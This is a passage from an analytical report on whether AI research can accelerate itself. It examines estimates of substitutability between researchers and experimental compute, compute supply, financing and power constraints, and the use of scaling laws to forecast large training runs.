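The frontier-experiment estimate has a more basic defect. The regression is supposed to measure how companies adjusted the number of frontier-scale experiments, K/T, but that number never changes if experimental compute is always one third of training compute.

For example, suppose the true σ is 2, the frontier run stays the same size, and chips halve in price. The company keeps its staff and runs four times as many experiments. Accurate data would show that experiments per employee quadrupled when the price of labor relative to compute doubled, which correctly gives an estimate of 2. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the number of experiments and the number of staff would both stay the same, so the estimate would be 0.

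The estimate can differ from 0 only if headcount changes. For it to be 2 in this example, the company would have to dismiss three quarters of its staff because chips had become cheaper. But headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic was doubling or tripling every year. This design would therefore probably produce an estimate close to 0 whether or not labor can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge part of this in a footnote, where they warn that the frontier-experiment estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. But the problem also weakens their argument for taking that version seriously, which is that σ collapsed when they added training compute to the regression, though it should not have changed if the raw-compute version were correct. In their data, training compute is just experimental compute multiplied by three. Adding it to the regression therefore holds constant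 the quantity whose response they want to measure, so σ would have collapsed even if the raw-compute version were correct. The frontier-experiment version accounts for 98% of the variation, but this is weak evidence for it because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

None of this makes a high σ more likely. σ is higher than the estimated −0.10 if companies ran fewer frontier-scale experiments as these became more expensive, but it could well be close to 0 if they ran more despite the price. The data cannot distinguish these cases, so the −0.10 estimate is very weak evidence of a compute bottleneck. The 2.58 estimate is weak evidence against one, mainly because of the shared trends.

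### How companies divide their compute

The ratio of one to three is also doubtful for OpenAI in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the underlying reports put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, but the $1 billion was an accounting charge that spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed a period of two years, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates research from training, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute. It estimated that the final runs for released models cost about $500 million, based on their size and duration.

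The other 90% went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. By this count, the company spent about nine dollars on development for every dollar on final runs, compared with the 33 cents that Whitfill and Wu's ratio would give. The total is itself uncertain because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter.

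Denain and Wu later applied the same method to two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Development spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
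| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

MiniMax's data fit the expectation that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for the leaders, but Z.ai's data do not. Even MiniMax's estimated share of spending on final runs depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models reduces that share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo experiments. The dollar figures also overstate how much computation goes into experiments, because chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

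An error in the ratio does not necessarily affect σ, even if it is this large. If the true ratio was nine to one in every year, Whitfill and Wu's figures for experimental compute are all too low by a factor of 27. In logarithms, this shifts every observation by the same amount, which changes the constant but not the slope. The ratio can also differ between companies without changing the slope, because each company has its own constant in the regression. The error would matter for estimating how many full-scale experiments a company has the compute to run for each frontier run, which is one third if the ratio is one to three and nine if it is nine to one.

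The estimate of σ could be wrong if the ratio changed over time, particularly if it changed along with prices. The ratio does seem to change. Morrison and colleagues reported that development's share rose from about half to 82% at the Allen Institute for AI. At OpenAI, R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. Most of these changes came at the end of Whitfill and Wu's period or after it, and much of the change may reflect the growth of post-training. The ratio could have been steadier before 2022, but there are no data to show it.

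### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, tried a different approach. They asked whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating by itself, which does not require a value for σ. They combine staff, experimental compute and inference compute into a single quantity, research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

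- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, provided that efficiency has been growing steadily.
- The proportional increase in research effort when AI becomes one point more capable.
- The number of points that capability rises when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among existing models, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that an equal gain in efficiency has the same effect. They also assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return to research is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. The condition then holds if one more point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or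 about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual gain uses the 16-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, published with the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4/16 = 0.087, or about 9% a point. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.56, a little over half of what the loop would need.

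Two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a note for METR. Its most important input is probably the growth rate of efficiency. The assumed tripling comes from a 2024 study of pretraining alone, while the ECI also reflects improvements in post-training. Cunningham and colleagues cite two growth estimates for the whole process of model development, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The following table gives the gain per point the loop would need under different growth rates.

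| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 15% |
| 3.5× | 3× | 13% |
| 10× | 3× | 7% |
| 3× | 2.5× | 13% |
| 3× | 4× | 19% |
| 10× | 4× | 9% |

If efficiency is improving tenfold a year and research effort is tripling, the reported 9% is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Switching from one published estimate to another therefore reverses the conclusion. The recent acceleration in pretraining loss would also support self-sustaining acceleration, to the extent that better algorithms caused it.

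The growth of research effort is also partly a guess. It should be an average of the growth in staff, experimental compute and inference compute, weighted by what companies spend on each, but the companies do not publish these shares. When Epoch AI broke down Anthropic's spending, it could not separate pay from other costs. For experimental compute, Cunningham and colleagues relied on an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. More recently, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Compute spending at the leading companies is growing faster than the market, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but these figures include the compute that serves customers.

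Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, while the share for R&D fell to about half, from nearly three quarters of compute spending in 2024. These estimates imply, as a rough check, that R&D compute about tripled, as the calibration assumes. The largest gap is inference compute for research, which has grown very quickly since coding agents arrived. If it made up a tenth of research spending and grew tenfold in a year while the other inputs tripled, the gain needed per point would rise from 15% to 17%.

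The 9% estimate has the weakest support. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how capability affects research effort, and they consider the fourfold gain behind the estimate very likely an overestimate. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% a point. Anthropic's engineers were also rating their own productivity, and labor is only one part of research effort. If pay is about a third of the cost of research and effort responds in proportion, a 9% gain in staff productivity raises research effort by about 3%. The loop may therefore be well short of the threshold, because making staff more productive doesn't reduce the cost of compute for experiments.

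The 9% figure may also be too low for the most recent models, because it is an average over more than a year of progress. Suppose the first eight points made engineers 1.2 times as productive and the next eight made them another 3.3 times as productive. The total is still fourfold, but the gain over the later eight points is about 15% a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

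They also suggest a way to estimate the missing number without surveys. Older research on the tradeoff between training and inference implies that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more inference compute. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, multiplying this by inference's share of research spending gives the increase in research effort per point. With a share of 10%, the increase is 1.5 to 3%. It could reach 15% only if inference took up at least half of the research budget. This estimate is no more reliable than the survey estimate, because it combines two studies of different tasks and generations of models. However, it depends on a spending share that AI companies could easily publish.

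### Measuring σ directly

Even a reliable calibration would apply only to the present, because whether an acceleration lasts depends partly on σ. Whitfill and Wu plan to measure σ with randomized trials, and Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies run them. A company would randomly assign different amounts of labor and experimental compute to its research teams and compare their progress. Random assignment would avoid the problem of shared trends. It would also be expensive, so they suggest two cheaper alternatives. One is to run the trial with AI labor instead of human labor. The other is to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

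The survey could show which input managers feel short of, but it would be a poor way to measure σ. With equal weights on labor and compute, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33% at σ = 0.5, 41% at σ = 1 and 46% at σ = 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish these. With a hundred times the labor, the increases are about 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold respectively, which even a crude experiment could tell apart. A company can give a team a hundred times as much AI labor but not a hundred times as many people, so the version with AI is more informative as well as cheaper.

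*RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, provides some of the tools for estimating σ by experiment. An agent receives a budget and pays from it whenever it generates data, trains a model or evaluates one. It can check its balance at any time, and when the money runs out, even a training run in progress stops. An experimenter can change the budget while keeping everything else the same, but would also have to vary the labor to estimate σ, for example by running more agents or letting them think for longer. If σ were 1, ten times the labor would increase research effort by the same percentage on any budget. If the percentage were lower on small budgets, σ would be below 1, and if it were higher, σ would be above 1.

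Letting agents choose how much compute to use and then comparing their scores would not be enough to measure the effect of compute on scores. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of AI coding agents, found a rank correlation of 0.55 between compute use and score over 312 runs, even among runs with the same agent and model. But an agent may continue because its search is going well, in which case success causes the higher compute use. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their compute budget completed the full 40 experiments with methods that needed less compute, so low use was not a sign of giving up.

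A randomized trial on small models would not show whether research needs more experimental compute as frontier models grow, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ. To find out, a company would have to repeat the trial with researchers trying to improve models of several sizes. If the compute needed for a given improvement grew in proportion to the size of the training run, that would support the frontier-experiment version, and if it stayed the same, raw compute would be the right input.

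## Money and chips for further experiments

A company that cannot replace experiments with more labor can still buy more chips to run them on. Better AI earns revenue and attracts investors, which helps pay for the chips, and the chips help make the next model better. This economic feedback loop increases the stock of chips, whereas the growth models above hold it fixed.

### How strong and how slow the economic loop is

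Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to include money. They do not put numbers into the longer version, but the values from their calibration allow a rough attempt. Let b be the proportional increase in a company's compute purchases when its AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and s the share of research spending that goes to experimental and inference compute. Leaving out purchases of data, progress accelerates if:

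0.56 + 6.5b + 6.5bs > 1

The 0.56 term is the strength of the core loop, which needs no new chips. The next term covers extra training compute, and the last covers extra compute for research. If pay is a third of research costs, s is two thirds, and b only has to be about 4%.

Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Claude gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, so a tenfold rise spread over those points is about 14% a point, far more than the condition requires. But much of that growth probably came from customers who were slow to adopt AI or who switched from a competitor, and neither source can last. The formula also assumes that a company can buy more chips without driving up their price, which is reasonable for one company but not for the whole industry.

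Self-improvement that meets the condition could still be slow. Training a new model takes about three months. Forethought estimates that getting a better chip design into factories and producing a stock of the new chips takes many months, and that building new chip factories takes years. Funding also takes time to pay out. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers and chips, and the lenders financing most of the chips expect to have paid out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

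Forethought nevertheless considers the slow loops more likely than the fast one to keep accelerating. Ignoring obstacles such as regulation, it roughly estimates the probability of continued acceleration at 50% for AI software alone, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. One reason is that doubling all the inputs to hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of computation per dollar. Another is that twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many factories. If these estimates are right, a shortage of experiments might only delay an acceleration until chip production caught up, which could take many years.

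### Chip supply and the price of compute

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than in earlier models of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's figure of 3.3-fold yearly growth in total capacity, which means doubling every seven months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) gives a newer figure of 2.5-fold yearly growth in quarterly sales, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over three years, capacity would multiply by 36 at 3.3-fold yearly growth and by 16 at 2.5-fold.

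One of these figures counts all the chips in existence and the other only new sales. But the total cannot outgrow sales for long, and its growth has also slowed. It roughly tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Sales growth shows signs of slowing further, although Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant. The signs may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, for which the company had recorded no sales by July.

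*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record spending on data centers isn't buying enough compute to meet demand. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, after years of compute getting cheaper. An experiment that took a million chip-hours therefore cost more than the year before, unless the company had locked in a price or found a more efficient way to run it.

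The cost of using a finished model has meanwhile fallen sharply. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) puts the fall at about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. These prices are for a fixed level of ability, so they overstate the savings for a company that always wants to use its best model for research.

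### More AI researchers, but no more frontier experiments

Cheaper inference lets a company run more AI agents as researchers. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as many agents. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Even a small fraction of those agents would far outnumber the researchers at any AI company.

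The number of experiments these agents can run depends on how large the experiments have to be. If a company's compute grows fourfold in a year and it divides its chips as before, it can run four times as many experiments of a fixed size and about seven times as many agents. But if an informative experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the frontier training run, and that run also grows fourfold, the company can run only as many experiments as last year. With equal weights on labor and experiments, seven times the labor then raises research effort only about 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5 and 2.6-fold at σ = 1.

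Frontier runs have grown about that fast. Our World in Data reports that the training compute of notable AI models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, while OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The largest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. About half of notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s. At 25% of their peak speed, all of these chips together would take about 26 days to do a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. If OpenAI assigned half of them to research, that half could do about seven such runs a year, with no time left for other experiments. Four times as many chips could do 28 runs of the same size, but still only seven if frontier runs also needed four times the compute.

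A company can avoid this shortage of frontier experiments by not making its frontier run larger. All the new chips could then go to experiments, and the number of near-frontier experiments would grow as fast as the company's compute. OpenAI did something like this when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. But a competitor could make a larger run, produce a better model and take the customers whose money was supposed to pay for the experiments.

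### Revenue, losses and debt

Revenue at the leading companies has grown very fast. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, up from about $9 billion when 2025 ended, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

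OpenAI is in a weaker financial position. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). OpenAI says its revenue is "rapidly growing". It has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is about a year's revenue at the November rate.

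As Cunningham and colleagues point out, AI companies' budgets depend mostly on what investors expect them to earn, not on current revenue. This speeds up the economic loop, because a company can use investors' money to buy chips before its AI has earned enough to pay for them. But the loop can also weaken if investors lose confidence, even when the AI hasn't changed.

To fund Anthropic's expansion, a separate company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses Anthropic's payments to service the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of this protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and repaid last. Five data center projects have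 borrowed another $15.2 billion on similar terms, with Google supporting the rent.

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders had put up nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. But most of this money depended on the credit of Broadcom and Google. The arrangement shows that lenders trusted established suppliers, but it is much weaker evidence that they would lend this much to an AI company alone.

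Shares tied to AI then fell. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, November 2026). Reuters attributed the drop partly to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, December 2026).

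The fall doesn't cancel loans that lenders have already committed, so its effect on the number of chips may not show for a year or more. But it makes selling new shares a more expensive way to raise money, at a bad time. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings to keep expanding. On a panel hosted by The Information with executives from three companies that rent out AI chips, the discussion treated capital as the main bottleneck. These companies are not neutral, because they need a lot of capital themselves.

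### Power and the size of the economy

Powering all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, whose *AI data centers* compares AI's current power use with that of New York state. Power has not yet stopped companies from building very large sites. Epoch AI found that by June 2026 the record for computing capacity in a single data center had been doubling every seven months, which is faster than chip sales are growing.

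Rapid growth in computing power cannot continue for long without enormous spending. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in a year while its computing power quadrupled, so each gigawatt supported about a third more computing power. If the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improved at that rate, power demand would almost double every year and reach about 700 gigawatts at the end of 2030. By comparison, the consultancy McKinsey projects 156 gigawatts for data centers by 2030, according to The Information. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion in up-front costs per gigawatt, the capacity added in 2030 alone would cost about $12 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's economic output. Spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output.

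Local opposition is a smaller obstacle so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's report that opponents stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and that companies have canceled projects worth $85 billion over three years. That total is less than a tenth of one year's spending at the current rate. Opposition could matter more if cancellations become common in places with spare power, because a site that already has a large grid connection is hard to replace.

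### Buying other companies' share

Even if the world's supply of chips stopped growing quickly, the leading companies could keep growing quickly for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had only about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) that they will outbid other buyers. A megawatt of computing capacity costs about $10 to $15 million, by Patel's figures, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million in revenue from one. A company with that much revenue can pay more for computing capacity than most other buyers can afford.

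About a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is going to OpenAI and Anthropic, Patel says. Anthropic has also agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. Patel thought OpenAI might begin to make a profit in the third quarter, but it didn't, and its bids for compute depend on investors as long as it loses money.

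Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80% in about three years, close to Patel's date. But that increase in share is only a fourfold gain, as much as OpenAI's compute grew in one year, and afterward the companies can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Patel expects capital spending to rise from a little over $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $2 trillion in 2028, or more than 40% a year. If chips also became 30% more cost-effective each year, as in the past, the compute bought annually would grow about 1.8-fold a year at the low end of that forecast, well below today's 2.5-fold.

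High revenue per megawatt helps a company buy new chips, but it also makes experiments more expensive. When customers want more computing than the company can supply, using a chip for research means giving up the revenue it would have earned from them. At Anthropic's best figure, that lost revenue could be three to five times what the chip costs. A company might still accept the loss if it expected the research to pay off later.

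### Forecasts with slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a compute slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. In its model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve as more compute is used for research. Compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper shows that, under these assumptions, growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute.

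A slowdown in compute growth therefore limits both the final training run and the search for better algorithms. For example, suppose that the horizon doubles every 131 days while compute grows fourfold a year. If compute only doubled each year, its logarithm would grow half as fast, and the horizon would take 262 days to double. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, the paper finds that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests.

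The model predicts a long delay largely because it ties algorithmic progress to compute. That assumption rules out an explosion through software alone, so the forecast is not evidence against one. The model also fits poorly with what has happened since. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, while the company's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. Loss and time horizon are different measures, and a few unusually large training runs could explain part of the change, but progress in proportion to compute would not have sped up so suddenly.

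Epoch AI expects no sudden stop if spending levels off. Companies would keep adding chips every year, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could keep training new models with the compute they had. But Epoch AI estimates that once the leading companies have bought up most of the available supply, maintaining fourfold annual growth in compute would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Four doublings would bring that to $16 trillion in 2031, which Epoch AI thinks the world could afford only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

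## Predicting large training runs from scaling laws

A company that cannot afford many large experiments can try to predict their results from small ones. In the version of Whitfill and Wu's model that counts frontier-scale experiments, a company with a fixed number of chips escapes the bottleneck only if it keeps getting better at these predictions. The main method is scaling laws, which can forecast the loss of a large pretraining run from runs that cost a thousandth as much. However, a valuable idea can change the loss by less than the forecast's error.

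### Fitting and using the curve

The simplest scaling law relates loss to training compute:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible loss, where a sets its size and b sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

To estimate E, a and b, researchers train a ladder, a series of models of increasing size built in the same way. The ladder in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has eight sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token). Microsoft AI fits the formula to a ladder of its current method, then trains models with a proposed change at several of the same sizes. For each changed model, it calculates how much compute the current method would have needed to reach the same loss. The efficiency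 gain is that amount divided by the compute the changed model used. A gain of 1.3 means the current method would have needed 30% more compute.

The last step is to check whether the gain persists as models grow. Changes that pass become part of the next baseline, and the process starts again.

The following table gives rough costs for this work, assuming six FLOP per active parameter per token, 100 tokens per parameter for the small models, and the earlier figure of $22 million for 10²⁵ FLOP.

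| Runs | Compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One ladder of the four smallest models | 6 × 10²¹ | $13,000 |
| 3,000 models with 760 million active parameters | 1 × 10²⁴ | $2.3 million |
| Two models with 23 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens each | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | $12 million |
| Main pretraining run, 34.7 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | $14 million |

Fitting and extrapolating the curve costs almost nothing, and a ladder for one idea costs about a thousandth of the main run. The work becomes expensive because it takes many comparisons. Microsoft AI trained several thousand models with 760 million to 4 billion active parameters to choose its mix of training data, so the second row is probably an underestimate. The comparison in the third row, between two data mixes for an earlier generation of models, cost almost as much as the main run. It showed that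 the mix that was better for small models was worse for large ones.

The startup Magic works in a similar way on a smaller budget. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company tests each change on three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps the change if the fitted curve suggests it will help at full scale. It checks these extrapolations with a run at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and a full-scale run every few months. Its latest runs at these two sizes cost about $0.5 million and $4 million.

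### How noise can hide a useful idea

Suppose b is 0.05. Using 1,000 times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 1,000^(−0.05), or 0.71, a cut of about 29%. An idea that makes training 1.2 times as efficient has the same effect as 1.2 times the compute, so it cuts the reducible loss by only about 0.9%. It would still save more than $2 million on a $14 million run, and thirteen such ideas together would make training more than ten times as efficient. Magic attributes its progress to tens of changes that multiply in this way.

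Two runs of the same method end with slightly different losses because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.5% of the reducible loss. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.7%, not much less than the 0.9% effect of the idea. If a company trains one model with the idea and one without, the better method will look worse about one time in ten. A worthless idea will appear to reduce the loss by at least 0.9% equally often.

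Repeating the runs helps, but the cost rises quickly as the effects of ideas get smaller. With three runs of each method, the 0.9% effect is a little over two standard errors. An idea that makes training 1.05 times as efficient cuts the reducible loss by only 0.24%, and the company would need more than 40 runs of each method to be equally confident about it. So if the ideas with large effects run out first, the cost of testing an idea rises even when each run stays the same size.

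The value of 0.05 for b comes from an early scaling law with no irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla law implies that b is about 0.15, but under that law, most of a large model's loss is irreducible. At a total loss of 2 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), the 1.2-fold idea lowers the loss only slightly, by about 0.018 nats under the early law and 0.009 under Chinchilla.

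### Forecasts from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an early scaling law showing that loss falls predictably with scale over many orders of magnitude. They also concluded that developers should use extra compute mainly to enlarge their models, with much less growth in data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow at the same rate, which meant that the large models of the previous two years had trained on too little data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* how later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how to count parameters and whether to tune the training settings at each model size. These details matter most in small models, so mistakes in cheap experiments had led companies to misdesign expensive runs.

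The best-known success of scaling-law prediction is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. The company reported in 2023 that it had predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

A scaling-law forecast assumes that the large run will use good hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Trying many settings at full size would cost too much. Greg Yang and colleagues found a way to keep the best settings roughly the same across models of different widths, so a developer can tune a small model and use its settings for a large one. They tuned a 40-million-parameter model to choose settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning cost about 7% as much as pretraining the larger model. Other researchers fit scaling laws that predict the best settings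 for larger runs.

Small models are harder to tune than larger ones. Lourie and colleagues sampled settings at random and found that 7.9% came close to the best loss in models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million. They then fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. With four combinations of settings per size, they could see no law. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. That many runs are still cheap at the smallest size, because a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip, so 256 of them cost at most about $500 at $2 an hour. But the largest test model was still tiny, and Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss itself compounds small errors. They also limit their advice to changes in the model, and think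 that research on training data probably needs other techniques.

Tests that extrapolate further show how large the errors can be. Marin, an open research community, trained 88 models for a scaling suite called Delphi. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting the loss of the seven largest from the other 81. Marin's forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, while a fit of the Chinchilla formula was off by 0.149. The most accurate method, a machine-learning model that corrects the Chinchilla fit, was off by 0.009 on average. Its error was about 0.005 on runs with roughly 3 and 33 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting, and 0.032 on the single run with 333 times as much. The 1.2-fold idea, at 0.009 to 0.018 nats, would be hard to detect in a run that much larger.

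*ArchSpace* (2026) reports smaller errors. Its scaling laws, fitted to runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the losses of larger runs with an average error of 0.32%, or about 0.006 nats at a loss of 2. The larger runs used the same training setup and range of tokens per parameter. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the standard formula predicted losses poorly across a 50-fold gap in compute and did worse as the gap grew.

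*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that prediction errors grow with the distance of extrapolation, partly because the exponent b is uncertain. Suppose the true value of b is 0.05 and the fit gives 0.055. The predicted reducible loss is then about 1.1% too low after a tenfold extrapolation in compute and 3.4% too low after a thousandfold one. The second error is as large as the effect of doubling the compute, and almost four times the effect of the idea equivalent to a 1.2-fold increase in compute. A company that uses smaller test runs to save money has to extrapolate further, so it needs a more exact fit.

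### Predicting differences instead of losses

A company can choose between two methods without accurately forecasting either one's loss. If both forecasts have the same error, it cancels when the company subtracts one from the other. Meta compared whole training recipes this way. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that its new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, to reach the same capabilities. A 1.2-fold gain would be harder to detect than one this large.

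In *Predictable Scaling* (October 2026), Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues tested how well the approach works for individual changes to two of Meta's recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on or buy. For each proposed change, they trained two scaled-down models, one with the change and one without, using less data and smaller internal tables. They used the relative difference between the two to predict the difference at full size. They also trained every candidate at full size to check the predictions, and repeated the baseline run to measure the noise.

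The scaled-down runs needed 88% less compute for the smaller model and 79% less for the larger one. Of the 14 changes tested on the smaller model, six had an effect larger than the noise, and the method ranked all six in the correct order. A random ranking would do that one time in 720. The other eight changes made too little difference to measure even at full size, so no scaled-down test could have ranked them reliably. For the larger model, assuming that the small-scale difference would hold at full size gave click predictions with errors of about twice the noise level. Extrapolating the training curves using data from past runs reduced the errors to below the noise level.

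The paper suggests that the method would extend to language models and cut the compute per idea by a factor of about five to eight, but its experiments cover only recommendation models. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) comes slightly closer to language models, finding that the same form of scaling law holds across many changes to a model's input features, including in a recommender built on a language model.

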